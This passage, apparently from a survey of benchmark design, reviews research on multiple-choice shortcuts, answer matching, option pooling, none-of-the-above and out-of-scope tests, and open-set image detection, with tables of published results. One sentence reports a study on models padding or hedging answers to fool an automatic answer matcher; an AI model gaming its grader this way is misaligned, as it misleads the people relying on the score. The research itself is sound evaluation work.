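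This is a better defense of the models' reasoning than of the score. Working out a question from its options takes skill, but users rarely provide options when they type in a question. Chandak and colleagues show a case in which the model DeepSeek-V3 chose the correct option from a list but answered the same question incorrectly without the list. When the score is used to support a claim about answers that models write themselves, the options are extra help, however the models use them.

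### Taking the list away

Answer matching removes that help because the tested model is given only the question and has to write its own answer. A second language model, the matcher, then decides whether this answer means the same thing as the benchmark's correct answer. Chandak and colleagues instructed their matchers that an answer could be more specific than the correct answer ("Labrador" for "dog") but had to cover everything in it, and that a number had to be within 1%.

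They compared ways of grading on MATH, a set of competition problems for which a rule-based program can check written answers reliably. Their measure of agreement was Scott's π,

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of items on which two gradings agree and Pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. If both gradings mark half the items correct, Pₑ is 0.5, so agreement on 75% of items gives a π of 0.5. The table gives each method's agreement with the program on the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

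| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Choose the option with the most probable wording, given only the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judge each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters matches it to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches it to the reference | 0.98 |

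In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, it gave the model credit for a problem the model could not solve unaided. The true-or-false format put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but often credited it with solving different problems, so similar averages don't show that two formats agree on individual problems.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, have no such program, so two of the researchers graded answers by hand. Good matchers agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the models had to write their answers, and some models changed places in the ranking.

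For 17 models on these two benchmarks, answer matching took no more compute than multiple choice, even with a large matcher. Models write less when they have no options. When given a list, they tend to solve the problem first, then try again or go through the options one by one if their result is not listed.

The larger drawback is losing questions. Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options ("Which of the following …"), or have several good answers, only one of which is listed. After removing these, Chandak and colleagues had fewer than half of their questions left. They lost many questions in law, psychology and history, but kept most of those with a single numerical answer. Because the remaining questions cover a different mix of subjects, a score on them doesn't support the original claim unless developers rewrite questions or supply more reference answers.

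Incomplete reference lists can cause graders to reject correct answers, the opposite of the error caused by multiple choice. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked a grader that was given only the reference answers. Over 624 answers, it accepted 5 wrong ones and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. They built another grader that also uses facts retrieved from Wikipedia when an answer does not match the references. On new questions, its average error on correct answers was about half that of graders given only references.

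A reference answer helps little for some tasks. There are too many good translations or summaries of a text to list, and the natural way to check a computer program is to run it. If a task asks for any network that contains a loop, finding the loop is easier than deciding whether the network is the same as a reference network. Models might also learn to write answers that fool the matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tricks such as padding or hedging an answer mostly failed, although one small matcher gave inflated scores.

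### Making the list longer

Benchmark makers who want to keep automatic grading often add wrong options instead. MMLU-Pro increased MMLU's four options to ten, using the language model GPT-4 Turbo to write the new ones. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the options-only classifier did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. This may be because the correct option and most of the wrong ones now had different authors, whose styles a classifier can tell apart.

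The new options had other faults. When Balepur and colleagues ran *BenchMarker* on both versions, it flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles, the correct option is "zero", and one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change". An option like this lowers accuracy because models that know the answer can choose it and be marked wrong.

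Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave models lists of between 4 and 100 Korean sentences and asked them to find the one with a spelling or spacing error. They used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length. For each faulty sentence and list length, they drew the correct sentences at random 1,000 times, either from the simpler half of their collection or from all of it.

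| Model | 4 simple | 100 simple | 4 from all | 100 from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 98% | 97% | 72% |
| A.X 4.0 | 98% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 99% | 80% | 93% | 21% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 100% | 71% | 81% | 14% |

The first three models did at least as well with a hundred simple sentences as with four from the whole collection, so the kind of wrong option affected their performance more than the number did. The simple lists may also have contained a cue, because the faulty sentences came from the whole collection and a long one could stand out among short, simple ones. Lee and Son did not test this.

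Some drop in score from 4 to 100 options is unavoidable even for a model that uses no shortcut, although the drop has been taken as a sign that the four-option scores overstated competence. HyperCLOVA X Think rejected three wrong options 92.6% of the time. If it had the same chance with every further batch of three, it would reject all 99 with probability 0.926³³, or about 8%. It actually scored 21%. A small error rate per option is enough to cause a large drop at 100 options, so the useful length for a list depends on how many similar alternatives the model will face in use.

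With the long lists, some models took a different shortcut and favored sentences near the start. Given a hundred sentences from the whole collection, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first twenty 71% of the time and EXAONE did so 64% of the time, although the faulty sentence was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. Prompt length was not the main problem for most models, because adding thousands of words of irrelevant text changed their accuracy little, but HyperCLOVA X Think did much worse when the added text was in English. These results come from one narrow task, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for questions about facts or reasoning.

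### Pooling the options of several questions

Plausible wrong options are hard to write, but many benchmarks already contain more of them than they use. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use answer pooling in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They take N questions about the same passage, image, video or topic and shuffle all their options into one list of M options. The model must answer every question from this list, using each option at most once. Each question's correct answer then competes with the answers to the other questions as well as with its own wrong options.

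Five questions with four options each give N = 5 and M = 20. Someone who guesses has 20 options for the first question, 19 for the second and so on, which makes 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible assignments. Only one is correct. In general, the probability of guessing the whole group is

(M − N)! / M!,

which here is 15!/20!, or about 5 in 10 million. Guessing the five questions separately succeeds with probability (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000. The chance of guessing any single question falls from 1/4 to 1/20.

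Pooling also weakens cues in the options. If every correct option in a benchmark is longer than every wrong one, a model can score 100% in the ordinary format by always choosing the longest option. In the pool, the model could still use length to identify the five correct answers, but not to match them to their questions. Matching them at random would get one in five right on average.

A model that recognises the correct answer should choose it in either format, provided that nothing else in the pool also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the difference between the two accuracies the "elimination credit", the part of a multiple-choice score that a model earned by ruling out the options written for that question. These are some of their results on QuALITY, which has questions about long articles:

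| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.787 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.766 | 0.562 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.24 |

The weakest models gained most from elimination, so ordinary multiple choice made the models look more alike than they were. The gap between the best and worst of the eleven models grew from 0.25 to 0.46. Because elimination helps some models more than others, it can also reverse their ranking, as it did for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 12B. Across eight benchmarks, every model tested lost accuracy when the researchers pooled the options.

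A pooled prompt is longer and more complicated than a single question, which might have caused the drop. To check, the researchers kept the questions, the correct answers and the size of the pool, but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. Five models that had averaged 0.76 in the ordinary format and 0.60 with pooling now averaged 0.84. On MMMU-Pro, seven models averaged 0.40 with ten options per question, 0.28 with thirty pooled options and 0.80 with thirty unrelated ones. The format itself therefore did little to lower the scores. Thirty options can be much easier than ten if most of them obviously belong to other questions.

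Some of the credit may not come from elimination. An option written for one question sometimes also answers another, so a model can lose a point for a good answer. The researchers used three language models to look for such cases, and at least two of the models found one for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. These cases could account for much of a small credit, but hardly for a credit of 0.24. Rebuilding the pools with a different shuffle changed scores by up to 0.03, so the strongest model's credit may be close to zero.

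Larger groups make the test harder, mostly because a model is much less likely to get every question right in a group of six than in a group of three, even at the same accuracy per question. When groups grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got completely right fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. Pooling also does not make a test depend more on its passage. Without the passages, models lost 56% of their QuALITY accuracy in the ordinary format and 49% with pooling.

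### Deleting correct answers from the pool

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, one of the options is correct, so a model can safely answer by elimination. Pooling makes it easy to remove this guarantee. If the testers delete a question's correct answer from the pool, the right response becomes "none of the above", while the question's own wrong options and the other answers remain as distractors.

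Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five correct answers in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. They measured the false-answer rate, the share of these unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway. It ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to almost 100% for Qwen3-8B. Seven of the eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered at least 87% of these questions. Qwen3-32B, though larger than Qwen3-8B, still answered 99%.

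A model's accuracy did not reliably predict how often it answered unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got 75% of the answerable questions right, but Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and Flash-Lite answered 70%. The rate also varied by subject and by test. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate rose to 38% on the science questions of GPQA and 54% on medical questions with images. The two gpt-oss models answered only about half of the unanswerable questions on RACE, a set of school reading tests, compared with 87% or more on QuALITY. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the rates may differ for models that reason before answering.

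The wording of the test also had a large effect. When the researchers returned to separate questions and included "none of these" as an option, false-answer rates fell to between 10% and 56%. However, ten of the eleven models also became more likely to choose "none" when the correct answer was among the options. Qwen3-32B, for example, never did this in the pooled test but did it on 11% of the answerable questions in this one.

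## Adding inputs for which no listed category is right

The easiest way to turn a closed-set test into an open-set one is to keep an input and delete its label from the list. For example, if a bank's assistant sorts customers' messages by topic, testers can remove the topic "lost or stolen card", which makes the message "I left my card on the train" a none-of-the-above case. Testers can also collect new messages that never had a label, which takes more work but can cover requests that nobody thought to list.

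Deleting a label works only if none of the remaining labels fits its inputs. BANKING77, a collection of messages to a bank sorted into 77 topics, has one label for lost or stolen cards and another for compromised cards. A message about a card left on a train could arguably go under either, so it may still have a right label after one of them is deleted.

The testers also have to decide how the classifier can decline. For a language model, they can list "none of them" among the options, allow that answer in the instructions, or give no hint. A program can grade the first two versions, because the right response is always the same phrase. With no hint, a model may object to the question or write the missing answer itself, so people usually have to read the responses.

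### The Know-No benchmark

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, tried all three versions on their Know-No benchmark, which has three parts. MC-Test consists of 1,000 four-option questions about children's stories, and Bank-77 of 1,000 messages from BANKING77. EquInfer consists of 1,049 passages from research papers, each missing an equation that the model has to pick from four options.

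They combined the results in a measure called OmniAccuracy,

OmniAccuracy = ½ (A₁ + A₀),

where A₁ is accuracy with the right answer on the list and A₀ is the average accuracy over the three versions without it. These are the results for GPT-4 (the version called GPT-4o), and for four people who answered 100 of the MC-Test questions between them under each prompt:

| | MC-Test, people | MC-Test, GPT-4 | Bank-77, GPT-4 | EquInfer, GPT-4 |
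|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer present | 100 | 98.67 | 69.40 | 44.71 |
| Deleted, "none" is an option | 96 | 80.17 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
| Deleted, instruction mentions "none" | 97 | 80.40 | 6.17 | 2.86 |
| Deleted, no hint | 93 | 41.30 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| OmniAccuracy | 97.67 | 82.98 | 36.30 | 23.15 |

On the stories, GPT-4 nearly matched people when the right answer was listed but did far worse than them when it was not. The Bank-77 figures are harder to interpret because only the models took that part of the test, so it is unclear how many messages still had an acceptable label among the other 76. Even with the right label present, GPT-4 chose a different one for 31% of the messages. Overlapping labels may therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy, but they could hardly explain a drop from 69% to below 7%.

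Grading without a hint can also reward memorization. Xu and colleagues counted a response as correct if the model wrote the deleted answer, which a model can do from memory if it saw the dataset in training. To check for this, they changed the underscores in the Bank-77 labels to hyphens. Llama 3 still wrote labels with underscores, so it had probably seen the originals.

### Misunderstanding the task or following the instruction

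Xu and colleagues concluded that the models' scores were overstated because the models did not understand what a classification task is. But the researchers asked for "the correct option", which implies that there is one, so a model that picks the least bad option may only be following the instruction.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, ran an experiment that bears directly on this objection. They gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to respond only with A or B. In one version of the prompt they added that the right answer might not be among the options, in another they added nothing, and in a third they told the model to choose one of the two regardless. A model scored a point if it said that neither option was right or gave the correct sum. The first column below is a control, in which one of the two options was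 right.

| Model | One option right | Both wrong, warned | Both wrong, nothing added | Both wrong, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 100% | 43% | 92% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base version | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 89% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

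Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do the sums, and a one-sentence warning raised its score from almost zero to 99%, so its failures without the warning are poor evidence that it misunderstood anything. GPT-4o ignored the warning, but the prompt still told it to respond only with A or B, a rule it had to break to score a point.

In another version, the researchers replaced the two numbers offered as answers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose one of the nouns every time. The models probably didn't think a noun was the sum, so here too they seem to have been following the instruction to choose. Scores rose when the researchers dropped the "A or B" instruction or let the models reason step by step. People who took a similar test showed some of the same bias.

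Training on human preferences may contribute, as the two versions of Qwen2-Math suggest, but the evidence is mixed. A DeepSeek mathematics model went from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then to 100% after further training on preferences.

Obedience can explain much of GPT-4's result in Know-No without a hint, where it got 41% on the stories, but it explains less of the other two results. When "none of them" is on the list, choosing it follows the instruction, yet GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer or no usable one to about a fifth of the questions. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found something similar in six models that answer questions about videos. After the researchers removed the right answer, the models were nearly as confident in the option they chose as before, and they gave "none of the above" very little probability although it was available. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B,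 scored from 18% to 30% depending on where "none of the above" appeared in the list, so testers should vary its position.

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), Gemma and Llama models sometimes worked out the right answer but then kept recalculating until their result matched one of the listed numbers, instead of choosing "something else". This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice responses and 14% of Llama's.

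### Making wrong answers costly

If models answer because a wrong answer loses them nothing, a penalty should stop them. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested this with the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. They deleted the right answer from each list of ten and told the models that a correct answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and ABSTAIN would score 0. In the main version of the prompt, they also told the models to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct.

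The researchers first had to find the questions for which deleting the official answer left no right option. Of 1,237 questions, they dropped 47 because the official answer seemed wrong and 72 because another option could also be right. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer was 1:04, but 15:60 was also on the list. Keeping such questions would have made the models look worse. GPT-5's rate of false answers, for example, would have risen from 10.2% to 13.5%.

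These percentages cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, so it is unlikely that the model chose a wrong option because it couldn't solve the problem.

| Model | Accuracy with the right answer present | False answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
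| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

All of these models abstained more than half the time, far above GPT-4's 2% on Bank-77, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Abstaining may also be easier in mathematics, because a model can check its own result against the listed answers. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini gave false answers to 42% of those it had previously got right.

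Changing the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13.1% with a penalty of half a point, 12.8% with one point and 13.2% with two. The model may still take the penalty into account, because a model that is nearly sure of its choice, or nearly sure that no option is right, should behave the same way under all three. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above c/(4 + c), which is 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties.

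The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave false answers 31% of the time when the prompt stated only the scoring rule, 33% with an instruction to abstain if unsure, and 9% with an instruction to abstain if no choice was correct. "If you are unsure" is a poor substitute because a model can be confident in an answer that is not on the list.

Two of GPT-5-mini's responses illustrate this. In one, it correctly calculated a sum as about 1.582, then chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it found that the answer was 3, noted that 3 was missing, and chose 6, the solution to a better-known problem, reasoning that "the intended answer must be 6". A student who suspects a misprint in an exam might do the same. It is still an error, because the prompt had said what to do when no option was right, but the model clearly noticed that the right answer was missing.

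### Sentences that express none of the listed relations

Deleting labels creates none-of-the-above cases artificially, but in some text tasks most of the real inputs are such cases. One of these tasks is relation classification, in which a program reads a sentence with two marked names or phrases and decides how they are related. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, a carpenter, and his wife Mary", it should label the pair Ed and 1561 "date of birth" and the pair John and 1561 "no relation".

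TACRED, a widely used dataset for this task, has 41 relations, and almost four fifths of its test examples belong to none of them. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, found that very few of these negatives were like John and 1561. Annotators labelled only some of the pairs in each sentence, and the selection favoured pairs likely to be related, so most negatives came from sentences that mentioned no relation of interest. Only 3.46% of the sentences had pairs with different labels.

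A model can therefore do well on TACRED by checking whether the sentence mentions a birth and whether the marked pair is a person and a date, without checking whose birth it was. For some relations, the types alone are a strong cue. For example, "religion" is the only one of the 41 relations that links a person to a religion. The researchers ran a TACRED-trained model on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that each contained a person and a religion. The model predicted the relation in 38% of them, and 42 of a sample of 100 of these predictions were wrong.

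To measure the problem, Rosenman and colleagues built a set of near-miss negatives from real text. They ran a model based on the language model SpanBERT over Wikipedia and picked sentences in which it gave two pairs the same relation, since at least one of the two was probably wrong. They then labelled the 10,844 pairs by hand. The next table gives accuracy separately for pairs with and without the relation, first for models trained on TACRED and then for two models trained to answer questions about a text.

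| Model | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on TACRED | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| KnowBERT, trained on TACRED | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on TACRED | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| BERT, trained on TACRED | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| SpanBERT, trained on question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| BERT, trained on question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% |

SpanBERT's 42.5% is partly due to how the researchers chose the sentences, since they looked for ones on which that model was likely to fail. They didn't select sentences this way for the other TACRED models, which still wrongly accepted more than a third of the unrelated pairs. The question-answering models did better on those pairs, perhaps because answering "When was John born?" requires connecting the date to a particular person.

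Adding half of the new examples to the training data, about 8% of TACRED's size, raised SpanBERT's accuracy on unrelated pairs in the other half from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its accuracy on related pairs fell only from 89.5% to 85.7%. Its F1 on TACRED's own test barely changed, from 70.8 to 71.0, so the improvement would not have been visible from that test alone.

The researchers recommend labelling every pair in the test sentences. If that is too expensive, annotators who label one pair should at least label every other pair of the same types in that sentence. For example, if they label Ed and 1561, they should also label John and 1561.

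### When almost every input is a negative

The share of negatives can matter as much as their kind. In *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification*, Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that get one or five examples of each relation they have to recognise, plus plenty of training data for other relations. In FewRel 1.0, a popular test of this kind, every sentence expressed one of five listed relations, and the best system was 93.9% accurate, compared with 92.2% for humans. FewRel 2.0 added none-of-the-above cases, which made up as much as half of the test. However, these cases always expressed another relation from the same small collection, whereas many pairs of entities in ordinary text have no relation at all.

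They converted TACRED into a more realistic test. They set aside ten relations for testing, drew five of them at a time as targets, and then drew the sentence to be classified at random from all the test data. With only five targets, 97.5% of the sentences were none-of-the-above cases. Accuracy means little when negatives are so common, so they reported F1 over the target relations. With five examples per relation, their best model scored 80.1 on FewRel 2.0 and 30.0 on the new test. With one example, it scored 75.2 and 12.4.

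They looked into several possible causes of the drop. Raising FewRel's share of negatives from 50% to 97.5% accounted for 35 of the 50 points lost with five examples and 33 of the 63 lost with one. Shrinking FewRel's training data to the size of the new set lowered scores by 1.5 and 5 points. Including pronouns and common nouns, which FewRel mostly leaves out, made the five-example task much harder, but not the one-example task.

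Much of this fall would occur even if error rates stayed the same, because precision drops when targets are rare, as it did for the hot-dog detector. A hypothetical classifier that finds 80% of the target relations and wrongly accepts 5% of the negatives has an F1 of 0.86 if half of the inputs are negatives, and 0.43 if 97.5% are. A low F1 on a realistic test is therefore not enough by itself to show that a classifier uses a shortcut, though it does give a better idea of the performance a user would get.

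The errors are better evidence of which cues the model used. The researchers read 50 cases in which the model had wrongly accepted a relation. In all 50, the sentence and the example it was matched to had the same types of entity, such as a person and a place, as in the TACRED models that Rosenman and colleagues examined.

The new test also separated two methods that the old one could hardly tell apart. Both compare a sentence with the examples of each relation and accept the most similar relation or none. The simpler method uses one threshold θ for everything. To make no errors, it needs

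similarity to own relation > θ > similarity to any other relation

for every sentence. People express some relations in many different ways, so sentences about them are not very similar to one another, and θ has to be low enough to let them in. It may then be too low for relations that resemble each other. The alternative is to have the network learn several points that stand for "none" and reject a sentence if it is closer to one of these than to any relation. In effect, each sentence gets its own threshold. With five examples per relation, the two methods scored 78.9 and 80.1 on FewRel 2.0, but 13.6 and 30.0 on the new test.

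Scores remained low in later work. In *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024) made two more tests in the same way, from New York Times articles and Wikipedia, and compared six methods on all three tests. No method was best in every setting, and the highest F1 in any of them was 34.6. They also ran a baseline that uses only the types of the two entities. It predicts "none" if no example has the same types and otherwise picks at random among the relations that match. On TACRED with one example per relation, the baseline scored 10.7 and the learned-points method scored 10.9. On the New York Times test with one example per relation, the baseline scored 18.0, higher than all but one of the trained methods.

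Some labels in those two newer tests may be wrong, because programs assigned them by matching sentences to a database of facts. If the database lacks a fact, a sentence that states it may be labeled "none", and a model that correctly finds the relation is then marked wrong.

Language models can attempt the task without any examples. In *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) wrote each relation as a sentence, such as "Amanda Knox was born in the city Seattle", and offered these sentences as multiple-choice options, along with "no known relations". On TACRED, this raised the F1 of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) from 48.1 to 59.4. Its F1 for only telling related pairs from unrelated ones rose from 72.8 to 78.4. Fewer than half of the relations it reported were correct, even though Zhang and colleagues had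 already removed all options that the entity types ruled out. Alam and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 30 sentences from each of their tests. On TACRED it found every target relation but also reported many that were not there, though 30 sentences are too few to estimate a rate.

### Requests that an assistant does not support

A bank's assistant also receives messages that match none of its topics. Researchers call the purpose of a message its intent, and call a message out of scope if the assistant does not support its intent. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected the dataset known as CLINC150, which has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents in ten areas of life, along with 1,200 out-of-scope messages such as "how are my sports teams doing".

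They tried several ways of rejecting these messages. One treats "out of scope" as a 151st intent and trains on 100 examples of it. Another rejects a message if the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold. BERT, the best model on supported intents, classified about 96% of those messages correctly with either method. But it caught only 40% of the out-of-scope messages with the first method and 52% with the second. Training on another 150 out-of-scope examples raised the first method's rate to 59%.

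These negatives are quite easy for an assistant with a narrower job to reject. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found that four had to do with banking and none with credit cards. A banking assistant can reject the rest because they aren't about banking, but its customers are more likely to ask for a banking service it doesn't offer.

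To test this, the researchers took the 15 banking intents in CLINC150 and removed five that resembled some of the others. For example, they kept questions about how much a bill was but removed questions about when it was due. They then trained models on five examples of each remaining intent. RoBERTa got 83.8% of the supported messages right in both versions of the test. It wrongly accepted 3% of the off-topic messages and 22% of the unsupported banking requests. A test with only off-topic messages would have underestimated the error rate on unsupported banking requests by a factor of about seven.

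The researchers tested whether shared vocabulary caused the confusions, since both kinds of question about bills contain the word "bill". They masked the five words that each pair of confusable intents shared most often, but most of the confusions remained. One message, reduced to "my water" and a blank, was still classified as a question about the amount of a bill, with a probability of 0.84. The models were evidently using other cues as well, or assigning a confident label to whatever was left.

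These models are small by current standards and had only five examples per intent, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. The method is easy to reuse, though. Removing supported intents from the list is the same operation as deleting the right answer from a multiple-choice question, and it produces negatives from the same subject area as customers' requests.

### When "none" is the easy answer

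A classifier that rejects everything gives no false answers, so a test that counts only false answers can reward it. Know-No comes close to doing this. In its main experiment, the prompts mentioned "none of them" only when the right answer was missing, so the wording of the prompt was a surface cue for the right response. A model that answered "none" whenever it saw the phrase would have scored perfectly on two of the three versions without losing points elsewhere. Kim and Jung's test has the same problem because it offers ABSTAIN only after deleting the right answer. Their results don't show how often GPT-5 would abstain when it should answer.

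In a smaller check on 250 questions from MC-Test and EquInfer, Xu and colleagues left the right answer in place and replaced one of the wrong options with "none of them". This should make a question slightly easier, if anything. The change hardly mattered on MC-Test, but three models got much worse on EquInfer, which is harder. The second and third columns below show how often each model was right in the two situations with "none" on the list, and the last column shows their average.

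| Model | Right answer present, no "none" | Right answer present, with "none" | Right answer deleted, with "none" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.7% | 45.6% | 1.9% | 23.8% |
| Claude 3 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 8.7% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3 | 30.3% | 15.3% | 38.9% | 27.1% |
| Mistral | 29.9% | 22.4% | 5.8% | 14.1% |
| Gemma | 20.4% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 9.6% |

Llama 3 scored highest on questions where the right answer was missing, probably because it tends to choose "none" in general. Adding that option also halved its accuracy on questions that had a right answer. The average of the two accuracies ranks Llama 3 above GPT-4, and would rank a program that always answers "none" above all five models, with a score of 50%. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model can tell when the right answer is missing or is simply biased towards or against "none".

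The same thing can happen when developers set a threshold. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues chose theirs to maximise the percentage of supported messages that a model labelled correctly plus the percentage of out-of-scope messages that it rejected. On BANKING77 with 27 intents removed, ALBERT rejected 89.5% of the out-of-scope messages but labelled only 20.3% of the supported ones correctly. The two add up to 109.8, and rejecting every message would give 100.

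Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su found that two earlier relation classification models assigned "none" to every sentence in SemEval, a dataset with 19 possible labels, and so got an F1 of zero. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 about one relation at a time and recorded "none" if no relation's probability reached 0.5. Many true relations fell below that threshold, and the average F1 over four datasets dropped from 47.6 to 35.0.

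Testers need at least two error rates from the same run, with the same prompt and threshold and with "none" always available. One is the false-answer rate a, the share of inputs with no right category that the model puts in a listed category anyway. The other is the false-abstention rate b, the share of answerable inputs that it rejects. Accuracy on answerable inputs can't replace b, because it counts both rejected and mislabeled inputs as errors.

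How much each rate matters depends on the share q of none-of-the-above cases in use. The share of all inputs on which the model makes one of these two errors is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose assistant A answers 40% of out-of-scope messages and abstains on 2% of in-scope ones, while assistant B answers 10% and abstains on 15%. If 5% of messages are out of scope, A makes about 39 errors per thousand messages and B makes about 148. If 97.5% are out of scope, as in the converted TACRED test, A makes about 390 and B about 101. B makes fewer errors than A once more than about 30% of messages are out of scope.

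The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Larson and colleagues reported how many out-of-scope messages a model caught but not how many of its rejections were right. Their reason was that a needless rejection only prompts the user to try again, whereas a false answer gives them a completely wrong response. This seems reasonable when the user wants a joke, but less so when their card has just been stolen. If a false answer is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection, assistant B becomes the better choice once about 4% of messages are out of scope.

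## Choosing unknown categories for an open-set image test

An image classifier can sometimes reject a picture without using its subject, because the picture is smoother or noisier than the pictures of the target categories. Open-set tests often allow this because their developers tend to take the unknown categories from a different collection of photographs, as in the pairing of CIFAR-10 with SVHN.

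### Shrunken photographs and the marks they carry

The best-known case also began with CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested whether classifiers trained on these pictures could reject pictures from other collections. They took 10,000 photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 10,000 from TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. They made two test sets from each collection, one by cutting a small patch out of every photograph and one by shrinking the whole photograph to 32 by 32 pixels. Many later papers used the same sets.

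At the threshold that accepts 95% of the targets, a standard network wrongly accepted 33.6% of the resized LSUN pictures. ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed, reduced this to 3.8%, but they had tuned its settings on 1,000 pictures from each unknown collection, so the collections were not entirely unknown. They considered the resized pictures more similar to CIFAR's than the cropped ones were, because a shrunken photograph still shows a whole scene.

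Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tried the same test with a blind baseline. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians, or bell curves, to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel, then flagged pictures whose pixel values were improbable under this model. Such a model has no means of recognising an object. They measured average precision with the unknowns as the category to be found,

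average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ,

where Pₖ is the precision at threshold k and Rₖ the share of unknowns found. A detector that guesses scores about the share of unknowns in the test. The chance levels below follow from the sizes of the test sets.

| Unknown pictures | Average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.77 | 50 |
| iSUN (another set of scenes), resized | 99.21 | 47 |
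| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03 | 50 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84 | 50 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06 | 50 |
| One CIFAR-10 category left out of training | 11.17 | 10 |

The last row is an average over ten runs, each with a different category left out. In these runs, targets and unknowns come from the same collection, and the baseline does hardly better than guessing. Trained classifiers score about 35 to 37, so the task is difficult but possible.

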